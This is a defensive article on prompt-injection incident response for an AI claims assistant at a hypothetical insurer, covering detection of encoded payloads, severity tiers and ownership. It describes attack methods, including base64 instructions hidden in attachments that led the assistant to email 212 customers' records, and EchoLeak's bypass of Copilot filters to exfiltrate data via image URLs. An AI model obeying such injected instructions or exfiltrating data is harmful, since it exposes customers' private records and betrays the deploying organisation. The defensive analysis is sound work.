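OWASP's incident response guide has useful warnings for the insurer's security team. It lists "encoded or obfuscated malicious instructions" among the common signs of prompt injection and suggests rules that flag encoded strings. It also states that spikes in anomalies are often evidence of an attacker testing a system or poisoning its data, and advises teams to preserve the raw material. If the engineer had done so, the 14 originals would still be available.

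However, a small attack may not cause a spike. If the insurer normally receives 60 harmless garbled files a day, the 14 malicious files raise the total to 74, an increase of about 23%. One of OWASP's sample alerts requires the number of unusual inputs to triple and the model's confidence to fall by 20%. The insurer would need 180 unusual files to meet the first condition. OWASP offers the alert only as an illustration, but any threshold high enough to allow for normal variation in damaged scans is likely to miss 14 extra files.

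The guide also splits the relevant signals across several headings. Encoded instructions come under attacks on prompts, while nonsense inputs come under anomaly detection. Drift, a change in a model's performance, has its own heading, although OWASP advises comparing it with changes in prompts. Data-quality monitoring appears much later, as a way to detect poisoned or manipulated data. A data engineer who read only that passage might ask whether someone had tampered with the model's training data. For the claims attachments the answer would be no, and nothing in the passage would lead the engineer to check them for instructions.

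*Input threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, labels monitoring an AI system's use as an information security control and handling anomalous input as a control for AI engineers. The division is reasonable, because deciding whether an input is unusual takes knowledge of the model. OWASP also recommends feeding the engineers' findings into the wider monitoring. But an organisation could easily assign the two controls to separate teams and never connect them, and engineers would then receive the alerts that security analysts need.

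The most serious gap is in a CoSAI sample runbook for detecting and responding to prompt injection. Its first step scans user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for "known adversarial templates". If the scan finds one, the runbook moves to containment, then alerts the SOC and logs the incident. If the scan finds nothing, the runbook ends with no alert or log entry. Base64 text is unlikely to match a template written in plain language, so the scan could miss all 14 of the insurer's attachments. The security team could not tell from the runbook's records whether the scanner had found a file clean or failed to read it.

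Other parts of CoSAI's framework would reduce the damage. It recommends logging every input and output, and using AI classifiers and semantic similarity checks as well as fixed patterns. An insurer that followed this advice would still have the payloads in its logs, although nobody would have a particular reason to look for them. Even when the scan flags a suspicious document, following the runbook could destroy evidence, because it allows staff to remove content before they alert the SOC. The framework's general advice is to make forensic copies before containment.

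The runbook needs a third result, "could not read", beside "found" and "not found". A file with this result should go on to further checks, and it should be logged even if nobody takes any other action. *Input threats* supports the logging, since it says that logging alone may be appropriate when confidence in a detection is low.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists a cloud security alert for ASCII smuggling, a form of encoded attack, and rates it "High", above the "Medium" rating for an ordinary jailbreak attempt. An organisation that sends these alerts to its SOC does not have to rely on a data engineer to recognise the attack. But the alert covers only one technique on Microsoft's own AI services, and there is no alert specifically for base64, the method used against the fictional insurer.

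### The decode-and-rescan rule

The insurer can close most of this gap by adding five steps to every ticket for garbled text. Ordinary software can do most of them.

Before anyone repairs a file, the software saves an untouched copy, along with the email it came in and the time the assistant read it. The data engineer works on a second copy. Some of the files are medical letters, so the insurer should restrict who can open the saved originals and set a date for deleting them.

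The software looks for base64 and simple ciphers, decodes what it finds and scans the result for instructions. It also makes invisible characters visible. *Input threats* recommends removing invisible characters and applying Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant forms of a character with a standard form. These steps help a scanner but change the file, so the software should apply them only to a copy. The software also needs a list of look-alikes, because normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a". An attacker may encode the text twice, so the software should repeat the process up to a fixed limit.

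**Analysts can check whether the decoded text addresses the model.** Most decoded blocks will be company logos, digital signatures or ordinary letters. Commands to disregard earlier instructions, search policy records or send the results to a particular address are far more suspicious. They can be hard to distinguish from legitimate content because claims documents are full of requests, such as a garage asking the insurer to pay an invoice. *Input threats* notes that detectors may need adjusting for agents whose normal data contains instructions. The insurer could use a second model to sort the decoded text, but OWASP warns that crafted input may influence such models too. The second model should therefore have no tools, and a person should review any case it marks as uncertain.

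The software compares the tool calls the assistant made soon after reading the file with those a normal claim requires. The assistant reads an attachment about every 29 seconds on average, so a search by time alone will pick up work on other claims. CoSAI recommends logging the documents retrieved, the tools called and a trace ID, which links the actions belonging to one task. With these logs, an analyst could see that 2 attachments led to lookups of 212 customers, when a claim normally concerns one.

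This check should run even if the software cannot decode the file. *Input threats* describes images that contain no readable text but whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to steer a model. In such a case, the assistant's behaviour may be the only evidence. The same applies if an attacker splits an instruction across several files, none of which looks suspicious alone. Microsoft rates its alert for unusual tool use "Low", which makes sense for an isolated oddity, but an unusual tool call just after a garbled attachment deserves much more attention.

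A match is either decoded text that addresses the model or a tool call that the claim does not explain. When the software finds one, it opens a security ticket with the SOC, attaches the original file and links the security ticket to the data ticket, which stays open because the file may still need repair. A SOC analyst then works through the four questions. In the insurer's case, the analyst would find 12 attempts and 2 injections that the model followed, resulting in a data breach. If the software finds no match, it records whether it decoded the file or could not read it, and the data team closes the data ticket as usual.

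Under this rule the insurer would learn of the theft on the same day, but the 212 records would still be stolen, because the assistant reads each file before the quality check runs. *Input threats* advises checking input as early as possible. The insurer could run the quality check first and withhold garbled files from the assistant until the other steps are done. On a normal day this would delay 60 of the 3,000 attachments, or 2%. Some claimants would wait longer for a reply, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of stopping the files most likely to contain an encoded payload.

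The rule does not help with attacks that never look like a fault. *Input threats* notes that "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous." White text in a neatly formatted repair estimate would pass the quality check, and no data engineer would see it. The insurer needs a separate security scan for those files, such as one that compares the extracted text with the words visible on the page.

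### The workload

A data team could reasonably object that most garbled text is harmless. Scanners misread pages, old programs use obsolete character sets and mail software makes mistakes. If the insurer sent all 60 of each day's garbled files to the SOC, analysts would spend hours looking at damaged receipts and would soon resent the rule.

The software does most of the sorting, though. Assume that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless garbled files. The number that need a person is

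60 files a day × 0.05 = 3 files a day.

If each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews take half an hour of an analyst's time. Even a false-alarm rate of 20% would produce only 12 reviews, or two hours' work. Applying the same check to all 3,000 attachments at the 5% rate would produce about 150 reviews a day, so it makes sense to start with the garbled files.

The 5% figure is an assumption, and the insurer would have to measure its own rate. *Input threats* recommends testing a detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the number of false alarms is acceptable. Ideally, the insurer would run the software on last month's garbled files, but it can't if its engineers overwrote the originals with repaired versions. In that case, it would have to keep originals for a few weeks first.

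A low false-alarm rate also does not measure how many attacks the software misses. At 3 false alarms a day, analysts would review 1,095 a year, possibly without seeing a real attack. *Input threats* warns that people asked to approve an AI system's actions tire quickly when most of the actions are harmless, and analysts reviewing damaged receipts could tire in the same way. The security team can test the software and the reviewers by occasionally adding a file that contains a harmless encoded instruction and checking whether it reaches the SOC.

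## Setting severity tiers

When a file with hidden instructions reaches a SOC analyst, the analyst has to assign a severity tier based on its urgency. The tier sets response times and determines who is told about the incident. If the hypothetical insurer grades incidents too low, the response to a theft of customer records could wait until Monday. If it grades them too high, staff will get calls at night about attachments whose hidden instructions the claims assistant ignored, and they will take the next call less seriously.

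### OWASP's highest-score method

In OWASP's incident response guide, the analyst scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on up to five dimensions of impact. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, list the dimensions:

- the AI system's functionality and performance
- the integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property
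- operational availability
- reputation and finance
- the effort needed to repair the damage

An incident's overall grade is its highest score on any dimension. In OWASP's example, an incident scores 2 for functional impact, 4 for data impact and 1 or 2 for everything else, so its data impact alone makes it critical.

The grade then sets the deadlines. For a critical incident, OWASP's sample targets are to start containment within 15 minutes, finish eradication within 4 hours and restore service within 8 hours. Executives should hear about the incident immediately. OWASP tells organisations to consider how important the system is, what harm it could do, what the law requires and what downtime costs.

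The 15-minute target makes sense for the insurer even if the records have already been stolen, because the claims assistant is still reading attachments and any of them could contain another payload. If attachments arrive evenly through the day, it reads about 31 in 15 minutes and 500 in 4 hours. The insurer can meet the target only if someone on duty can switch off the assistant's email tool without waiting for its developers.

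OWASP defines eradication as removing the malicious component or addressing the root cause. Nobody can fix the root cause of prompt injection within the four-hour target, so the insurer should treat eradication as complete when staff have removed every copy of the payload and closed the route by which the data left.

### Highest score or average

The obvious alternative is to average the scores. If the three unspecified dimensions in OWASP's example all score 1, the average is

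(2 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.8,

which rounds to 2, or medium. The organisation has suffered the worst possible loss of data, and four mild scores have hidden it.

Weighting the scores reduces the problem without removing it. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, combines five metrics, each scored from 0 to 10. One metric, the importance and sensitivity of the affected assets, has a weight of 25%. If an incident involves the organisation's most sensitive data and scores 10 on that metric but 2 on each of the other four, its total is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, which is below the middle of the scale.

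Averaging also treats grades as measurements, although a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2. In its separate scoring system for vulnerabilities in AI agents, OWASP warns against averaging scores across findings because the result has no meaningful interpretation. The same warning applies to averaging the dimensions of a single incident.

The highest-score rule has a weakness of its own, which is that one mistaken 4 decides everything. Suppose an analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a 4 on each of the five dimensions, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one is

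1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Overrating one dimension would barely change an average, since raising a single score from 1 to 4 adds only 0.6. Responders are most likely to overrate reputation, because in the first hour nobody knows how the press will cover the incident.

Repair effort also seems a poor reason to rate an incident critical. If an attacker gets a chatbot to tell a joke and the developers need a month to rebuild its filters, the month matters for planning but does not justify a 15-minute deadline. The insurer should keep the highest-score rule, leave repair effort out of the initial grade and require a fact, such as the number of records sent, to support every score of 4.

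### Wording, harm and reach

An organisation must also decide what evidence to base the grade on. Some public templates start with the wording of the payload. *Playbook*, a template for responding to prompt injection, rates indirect injection as critical, direct injection as high and jailbreaks as medium. An analyst can read a payload in minutes, while collecting the logs may take hours. But the wording shows only what the attacker wanted. Under these ratings, all 14 encoded attachments in the insurer's case would be critical, including the 12 that the assistant ignored. If a customer typed instructions that made a chatbot hand over thousands of records, the grade would be lower.

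The template also has a decision table based on outcomes, which conflicts with its list of payload types. The list rates a request to repeat the system's confidential instructions as medium, but the decision table calls for immediate containment if the system reveals them. Microsoft does not consider extracting these instructions a vulnerability. More seriously, *Playbook*'s flowchart classifies an injection with no impact as a false positive, so the insurer's case of the harmless word would not be counted.

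Grading by harm corrects both errors. PointGuard AI takes roughly this approach, giving observed evidence more weight than hypothetical worst cases. Customers and regulators care about harm, and an analyst can check it against records. But the grade then depends on when the analyst looks. A payload in the memory of an agent that makes payments may have done nothing on Monday and emptied an account by Tuesday, and a grade based only on harm would stay at the lowest tier until the money was gone.

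Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* also bases severity on potential harm. Its top level, P0, covers agents that have caused or are causing harm, such as unauthorised payments or a breach of personal data, and requires a response in under an hour. P1 covers potential harm, including successful prompt injection, and requires a response within four hours. This gives an early warning about the payment agent, but only after it has followed an injected instruction. The same four-hour limit applies to a chatbot without tools that someone has persuaded to change its speaking style.

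Meghnagi and colleagues recommend grading severity by what the model did and what data and resources it could have accessed. They advise investigators to ask what the compromised session could reach, including documents, tools and other systems that trusted the model's output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in simpler terms. It suggests asking about harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, then whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions.

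Harm plus reach is the best of these bases, because a followed injection proves that a stranger can direct the system, and the system's reach indicates what the stranger could do next. But a system's reach hardly changes between incidents. If wide reach alone made an incident critical, every incident involving the claims assistant would be critical, and the tiers would not help anyone decide what to do first. The outcome should therefore set the tier. Reach should move it by one tier at most, and only if the system followed the injection.

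### Vulnerability scores and incident grades

Vulnerability scores measure something different from incident severity, so they can't replace severity tiers. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the difference. An attacker could send an email with instructions that seemed to address a human reader, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When Copilot processed the email, the instructions could make it put confidential data into the address of an image. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the attacker wrote the link in a format that Copilot's link filter missed, and the image loaded automatically. The image request sent the data out through a Microsoft service on a domain that the security policy allowed.

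Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The flaw's score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 7.5, or high. GCVE (2025) reproduces both assessments. In both, the attacker needs no account and no action by the victim, and the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft also judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the vulnerable one and alter some data, but the database's assessment rules out either effect.

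Neither score depends on whether anyone carried out the attack. The record also includes a 14 June 2025 assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which lists exploitation as "none". That assessment came only three days after the flaw became public, but *EchoLeak* also reports no use in the wild. Researchers at Aim Labs had found the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it before disclosure.

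An organisation using Copilot in June 2025 therefore had a critical vulnerability and, as far as anyone knew, no incident. If its security team had searched the logs and found a payload that Copilot had followed, it would have graded the incident by what data had left the organisation. The vulnerability's 9.3 score would have justified searching quickly, but it did not measure how sensitive any stolen data was.

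Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities rates prompt injection by its security impact. A flaw is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without user interaction. If the victim has to click something, the rating falls to "important". The lower rating makes sense for a vulnerability, since an attack that needs a click will fail more often. Lowering an incident's severity for the same reason would be a mistake, because the data is just as exposed once the victim has clicked.

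OWASP's scoring system for agents, known as AIVSS, measures reach in more detail. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics, including the agent's autonomy, tools, long-term memory and connections to other agents. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if the attack is theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1.00 for weak or absent defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

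In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5. With a demonstrated attack and no defences, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1, or high. In another example, an employee poisons the database an agent relies on, and the score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw.

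AIVSS is still unsuitable for grading incidents. If attackers began using the goal-changing flaw, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score only from 7.1 to 7.2, even though much more would have changed for the organisation under attack. In incident response, AIVSS is mainly useful for its list of characteristics, which can help a team rate each agent's reach before an incident. Calculating the scores themselves requires version 4.0 of CVSS, while both EchoLeak scores use version 3.1.

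### Four tiers from outcome and reach

The insurer needs two facts to grade an incident. The first is the system's reach, which it can rate in advance. A system has wide reach if it can send other people's confidential data outside the organisation, make payments, change important records or run code. Otherwise its reach is narrow. The claims assistant has wide reach because it can look up policies and send email. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) argues that responders should also establish how much an agent can do without approval, since this determines how fast harm grows. An agent can therefore count as having narrow reach if people must approve all its consequential actions and really check the requests.

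The other fact is the worst outcome the analyst has found so far:

| Worst outcome found | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Low | Medium |
| Limited harm: a few people affected, or damage that staff can reverse | Medium | High |
| Serious harm: many people affected, a large sum lost, or major damage that staff cannot reverse | High | Critical |

The organisation has to set its own numbers for "a few", "many" and "large" before an incident, when nobody has a reason to argue for a convenient answer. The grid applies only to incidents, so attempts that remain events have no tier.

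Each tier then needs a deadline:

| Tier | Start containment within | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 15 minutes | Hourly |
| High | 4 hours | Daily |
| Medium | 1 business day | When the case closes |
| Low | 1 week | In the quarterly report |

The 15-minute deadline and the hourly and daily updates come from OWASP's incident response guide. The other deadlines come from a different OWASP project's response playbook for agents, as RockCyber reports it. That playbook, still at version 0.0.0, allows an hour for critical cases. Microsoft also uses four hours for its second level. The agreement is reassuring, but all these times are practitioners' judgements, and an organisation should adjust them after timing its own responses.

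An incident moves up one tier if the payload is in a memory or database that the system will read again, because deleting the original email will not end the attack. It also moves up one tier if the instructions, or output they influenced, have reached another agent. In one of OWASP's AIVSS examples, a crafted message passes through a customer-facing agent without harming it but makes the agents behind it fail, so an analyst who checked only the first agent would find nothing wrong. If the attacker has obtained regulated data, such as medical records, the incident is at least High whatever the system's reach, because a legal deadline may already be running.

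An incident moves down one tier only if a log shows that something outside the model limited the attack. For example, the log might show that a clerk refused to approve an email the claims assistant had written containing a stolen policy. AIVSS similarly requires assessors to assume that defences are weak or absent unless they can demonstrate otherwise. The insurer should not lower the tier just because no customer has complained or the assistant ignores the payload when an analyst retries it.

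Incidents with incomplete logs need a separate rule because "no harm found" may only mean that nobody could check. For these, the analyst should assume limited harm until better evidence arrives, which makes an incident at the claims assistant High. Assuming the worst possible harm would be safer in one sense, but it would encourage staff to switch everything off. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to excessive system-wide suspension. Removing the assistant's email tool would block the most likely route for stolen data and let claims staff keep using its summaries.

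Analysts should revise the tier as they learn more, but the record should keep the highest tier that the evidence supported. Otherwise a serious incident that staff handled well would appear in the quarterly report as a minor one.

### Four graded events

Four invented events show how the grid compares with the simpler methods. The payload grades follow *Playbook*'s list.

| Event | By wording | By harm alone | By outcome and reach |
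|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks 400 direct injection attempts against a shop's chatbot in a day | High | None | No tier, recorded as events |
| The claims assistant follows a hidden instruction to add a harmless word to an email | Critical | None | Medium |
| The claims assistant emails the records of 212 customers to an outside address | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| An analyst finds a planted instruction in the memory of an agent that can make payments | Critical | None | High |

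The 400 blocked attempts have no tier because the chatbot never acted on them, but the filter may have missed others. If it catches 99% of attempts, about 4 more got through. An analyst should look for those in the chatbot's replies, and any that the chatbot followed would be an incident.

The injection that produced a harmless word is rated Medium because the claims assistant has wide reach. The insurer has one business day to find out how the payload worked and search for similar ones. The same injection against a chatbot without tools would be rated Low.

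The theft of 212 records combines serious harm with wide reach, so it is Critical before the analyst considers any reason to raise the tier. OWASP's method would also result in a Critical rating if the analyst scored the data impact as 4. The rule on regulated data doesn't affect the tier here, but it would have mattered if the assistant had sent out a single customer's medical letter and the analyst had found a reason to lower the tier.

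The payment agent incident starts at Medium, since the agent has wide reach but has done no harm, and the stored payload raises it to High. High allows four hours, but the agent might read its memory again in ten minutes. Switching off the payment tool takes one person a few moments and is easy to reverse, so the analyst should do it immediately, whatever the tier. The incident can then stay at High while the team investigates. If nobody can disable the tool before the agent's next run, the team should treat the incident as Critical.

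### Alert fatigue and escalation

An analyst who spent 10 minutes on each of the 400 blocked attempts would need about 67 hours. People who face that many alerts stop reading them carefully, so the SOC should receive the blocked attempts as a single alert with a count.

OWASP suggests a rule that suspends the access key involved and notifies the person on call if one IP address fails more than 50 content checks in 10 minutes. This would catch an attacker who sends attempts quickly. But if the same 400 attempts arrived evenly over a day, fewer than 3 would fall in each 10-minute period and the rule would never trigger, so the shop also needs a daily threshold. The insurer would also have to group attempts by sender or payload, because its attachments arrive through a mail server and many can share one IP address.

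OWASP recommends prompt fingerprinting to recognise repeated payloads. This reduces each malicious prompt to a short code called a hash, which software can use to group matching attempts across users. An ordinary hash changes completely if the attacker alters one character, so the software should first standardise spacing, capital letters and look-alike characters. To match reworded instructions, it will also need to compare prompts by meaning.

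Grouping alerts leaves analysts with fewer to review, and severity tiers limit how many of those they escalate. OWASP advises organisations to teach employees that "not all instances of successful prompt injection necessitate reporting or escalation". It is right about escalation, because a Low or Medium incident does not require a call to an executive.

The advice on reporting is riskier because an employee who notices an odd sentence in a chatbot's reply cannot see which tools the chatbot called or what it stored in its memory. The sentence might be the only visible sign of an attack that also copied customer records. Employees should therefore report any sign that a chatbot followed an injected instruction, preferably through a form that takes less than a minute, and someone who can read the logs should decide whether to escalate.

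## Deciding who owns the incident

A severity tier sets a deadline, but someone must be responsible for meeting it. If the hypothetical insurer's claims assistant has emailed the records of 212 customers to a stranger, the SOC, the engineers who run the assistant, the claims department and the lawyers could each reasonably take charge, or assume that someone else has. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident and warn that "without clarity, no one responds".

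ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in audit, security and governance. It asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused serious harm at their organisation. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (CISO) (13%). Another 20% didn't know. The respondents work for different organisations, so the spread of answers doesn't prove confusion within any one of them. The 20% is more worrying, because people in these fields ought to know.

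### Four decisions called ownership

Owning an incident can mean declaring it, investigating it, switching the system off or fixing the cause. If an organisation names one owner without saying which of these it means, it will probably find out during an attack that two people expected to make the same decision, or that nobody expected to make it.

Whoever declares the incident must be on duty when the evidence arrives and not be afraid of being wrong. In its 2026 guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft recommends making escalation "psychologically safe", because a late escalation can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. An analyst who needs the developers' permission to declare an incident in their product does not have that safety.

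Investigating a prompt injection incident requires knowing how attackers behave and how the application assembles the model's input. Few people know both, so the investigation usually needs two people.

Switching the system off requires a login as well as authority. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought it would take no more than an hour. Some of the 56% are auditors or privacy staff who would never shut a system down themselves. But only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, which suggests that many shutdown processes are untested. An engineer who works office hours can't be the only person able to disable the claims assistant's email tool, because the assistant reads 21,000 attachments a week and, if they arrive evenly,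 16,000 of them come outside a 40-hour working week.

Fixing the cause is slower and involves a business choice. The insurer could permanently stop the assistant from sending email, but claims staff would then have to write every acknowledgement themselves. A security analyst can recommend this but doesn't control the claims department's budget.

The compromise of the coding assistant Cline shows why the decisions need different owners. The developers were in a good position to fix the problem quickly, but they revoked the wrong token. Someone else assigned to confirm that the exposed token no longer worked might have caught the mistake.

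### Who should be in charge overall

Four teams could plausibly own the incident. The last column below is an inference from each team's incentives, because nobody seems to have measured how often those incentives distort a response.

| Team | What it can see | What it can usually do | What it may prefer not to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC or incident response team | Alerts, sign-ins and network traffic, plus the AI system's logs if someone has connected them | Declare incidents, lock accounts, call people at night | An attack it lacks the skills to investigate |
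| AI engineering | Full prompts, raw outputs, tool calls and settings | Disable tools, change instructions, go back to an earlier version | A flaw in its own design |
| Product team | Customer complaints and the cost of an outage | Set priorities and pay for a fix | A reason to suspend its product |
| Trust and safety, which handles harmful content and abusive users | User reports and the conversations behind them | Remove content and block users | A data breach behind an apparent content problem |

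The SOC often has the least visibility into prompt injection. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data, the network logs show only another successful request. A SOC that sees only those logs could be formally responsible for prompt injection and never detect a case.

AI engineers see the model's behavior most closely, but they would be judging their own work. Even an honest engineer who has spent months watching a model produce strange answers will easily mistake an injection the model followed for another strange answer, much as a data engineer mistakes an encoded payload for a mail fault. Product managers know best what an outage costs, but they are also accountable for it.

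Trust and safety has a stronger claim to own some jailbreaks. NIST's *AI incident response sketching problem space*, a set of workshop slides, proposes one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction, with the second focused on harm to national security and public safety. A customer who gets a chatbot to write dangerous instructions fits better under misuse, while the stolen policy records are a security matter. NIST also planned a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, so official advice on ownership may change.

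The security incident response team should own the incident overall. It has the authority to declare incidents, it usually has someone on call, and it didn't build the assistant. Its main weakness is its limited view of the system, but the organisation can improve that by sending the team the assistant's logs and putting an AI engineer on call. That would be much easier than making engineers neutral about their own design.

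Someone on that team then has to take command. Microsoft writes that an incident commander must have clear authority and draw on technical experts, but does not need to be the most expert person involved. A single commander becomes more necessary as more people take part. Microsoft (2026), describing its work with the insurer AXA XL, notes that security staff, executives, lawyers and insurers all act at once in a live incident and can slow containment if they haven't coordinated beforehand.

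An AI engineer in command would spend less time explaining the system to colleagues, and a small company may have no alternative. In that situation, the company should require someone outside the engineering team to approve closing each case.

### CoSAI's two charts

A RACI chart is a convenient way to record these choices. The person responsible for a task does the work, and the person accountable has the final say. CoSAI includes an example in its executive summary and tells organisations to adapt it. It covers three of the four decisions:

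| Decision | Who does it | Who has the final say | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | The analyst who finds the payload has to wait for the engineer |
| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Nobody independent checks the conclusion |
| Take the model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Nobody can act if the engineer is asleep |
| Fix the cause | No entry | No entry | The case closes and the weakness remains |

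This chart omits the SOC. That makes some sense when a model has become less accurate, since an engineer would notice first. For prompt injection, it puts the decision in the wrong place, because the first evidence may be a suspicious email or an unexplained data transfer. The commander has the final say on declaring an incident, but can't declare one if the engineer never raises the case.

The commander is only consulted on the technical investigation, so if the engineer concludes that the model "just made a mistake", the commander has no formal power to order a second look. CoSAI also lists the legal team as consulted before the model goes offline. Lawyers may have good reasons to preserve evidence or warn customers, but the deadline is 15 minutes, so the organisation should get their agreement in advance.

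The chart has no row for repairs partly because it is short. Elsewhere, CoSAI asks for clear ownership of improvements after an incident, with deadlines, and for clear authority to disable a system or return it to an earlier version. An organisation that copies only the chart will miss both.

CoSAI's other chart covers the upkeep of machine-readable playbooks. It makes product managers accountable for defining "severity, impact, and priority", with SOC staff responsible for the work. A playbook can store a number for each of the three. CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data, for instance, has a severity of 75 and an impact of 60. The chart doesn't give product managers the right to grade a live incident.

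The distinction is easy to lose because CoSAI says these scores can support automated triage. If a product manager approves a low number in March, software could give an attack in October a low priority before anyone has read the case. Product managers should contribute what they know about business impact, which a SOC can easily underestimate, but the commander should have the final say on severity. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection omits all three numbers, so an organisation that adopts it has to set them itself.

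### OWASP's chart and extra roles

OWASP arranges its example chart by role instead of by decision. The incident response team handles containment, forensic analysis and root cause analysis, and the head of security is accountable. Product owners assess the effect on the business and weigh any loss of features. This chart is a better starting point for prompt injection than CoSAI's because it does not leave the investigation solely to the people who built the system.

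OWASP's chart has no entry for declaring an incident, and it splits the power to stop the system between the head of security, who is in charge of containment, and the head of engineering, who is in charge of returning to an earlier model. OWASP's list of extra roles adds a model governance lead, who decides whether to roll back the model or use the kill switch. An appendix describes the same role as checking versions, access and documentation, and doesn't mention the switch. An organisation that adopted all these roles could have three people who each believed the decision to stop the system was theirs.

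Encoded attacks are also likely to be missed under this chart. Data scientists review anomalies, consult quality assurance and compliance staff, and inform DevOps, the team that releases and runs software, but they are not assigned to consult or inform security. The incident response team consults data engineers once it has a case, but data engineers have no row in the chart and no stated duty to report anything. The insurer could therefore follow the chart exactly and still close 14 malicious attachments as garbled text.

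OWASP lists nine AI roles to add to an ordinary response team. The most relevant is the prompt injection and abuse analyst, who reproduces malicious prompts and works out how far their effects spread. This person could answer the four questions that identify an injection. A machine learning engineer traces faults in data pipelines, and an AI product owner explains what the business needs from the system.

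Few organisations need nine new employees to fill these roles. OWASP accepts that one person may hold several roles and that outside advisers can fill others. It also suggests calling in a core team for every incident and specialists only for certain cases. For prompt injection, the core team should include the analyst, even if that person is a SOC employee with some extra training.

### Team structure by size

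OWASP suggests a different structure for each size of organisation:

| Organisation | Team | Cover and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 employees | 5–7 people, most with other jobs; a security analyst doubles as AI security specialist | A contact list with deputies, short runbooks and an outside firm to monitor alerts day and night |
| 200–2,000 employees | 8–15 people from existing teams; experienced SOC analysts learn about attacks on AI | A machine learning engineer and a data scientist take weekly turns on call; exercises every quarter |
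| Over 2,000 employees, or in a regulated sector | A permanent AI response team under the CISO or chief AI officer, with separate groups for testing, governance and threat intelligence | Regional managers hand over around the clock; agreements with cloud providers to isolate models quickly |

The sizes are practitioners' judgement, and the figures need to be read with some care. If a medium-sized organisation has only one machine learning engineer and one data scientist in the rotation, each is on call for 26 weeks a year. A few resignations or holidays would probably make that rotation unworkable.

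In a small organisation, the outside monitoring firm will often be the first to see an attack at night. Its analysts can't disable an email tool they have no access to, and they may not want to cause an outage at a client without written permission. The organisation should therefore authorise them in advance to switch off named tools under specified conditions.

Insurance is a regulated sector, so OWASP's table would put even an insurer with 150 employees in the top group, which calls for a permanent team with regional managers. That is far more than a company of that size needs. What the AI system can access and do is a better guide to staffing than headcount alone. An insurer whose one assistant can read policy records and send email needs someone who can disable those tools at any hour, but it can borrow most of the other skills.

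### Providers, builders and customers

Ownership of an incident is harder to assign when more than one company is responsible for the system. Suppose the insurer bought its claims assistant from a software company, which pays another company for access to the underlying model. The insurer's own engineers then set the assistant up. CoSAI divides responsibility in such arrangements between providers and consumers. Providers make the model robust, secure the servers it runs on and build in standard guardrails. Consumers control prompts and context, filter content in the application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

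The software company does not fit neatly on either side. CoSAI counts "agent developers" as providers and "application developers" as consumers, and a firm that sells a claims assistant is both. Three parties make a clearer division:

| Party | What it controls | Evidence it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the servers it runs on | Inputs and outputs, if it keeps them |
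| Application builder | How the prompt is put together, which tools exist and what the system logs | The full input and the record of tool calls |
| Deploying organisation | Which records and mailboxes the assistant can use, and the response to customers | The original attachment and the emails that left |

The insurer can establish by itself that a payload arrived and that records went out. It may need the software company's logs to show that the model received the payload and followed it. The model provider can train the model to resist such instructions, but had no say in the insurer's decision to give the assistant access to both policy records and email.

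Some suppliers make the evidence easier to reach. Microsoft's *Reconstructing AI activity investigations* (2026) describes how customers' response teams can use the company's security services to find out which agents are deployed, what data they may access and whether they used that access as expected. Microsoft is describing its own services, so customers should test them on a harmless injection before relying on them.

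CoSAI advises organisations to define incident roles in their contracts with model providers, cloud services and makers of the software that connects them. OWASP lists breach notification, service levels, liability and the right to audit among the contract terms to review, but it places this review after an incident. By then a customer can find out what it agreed to but has little chance of improving the terms. OWASP also recommends adding breach notification to purchasing requirements, which is better because the customer raises it before signing.

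For prompt injection, the insurer's contract should secure at least three things.

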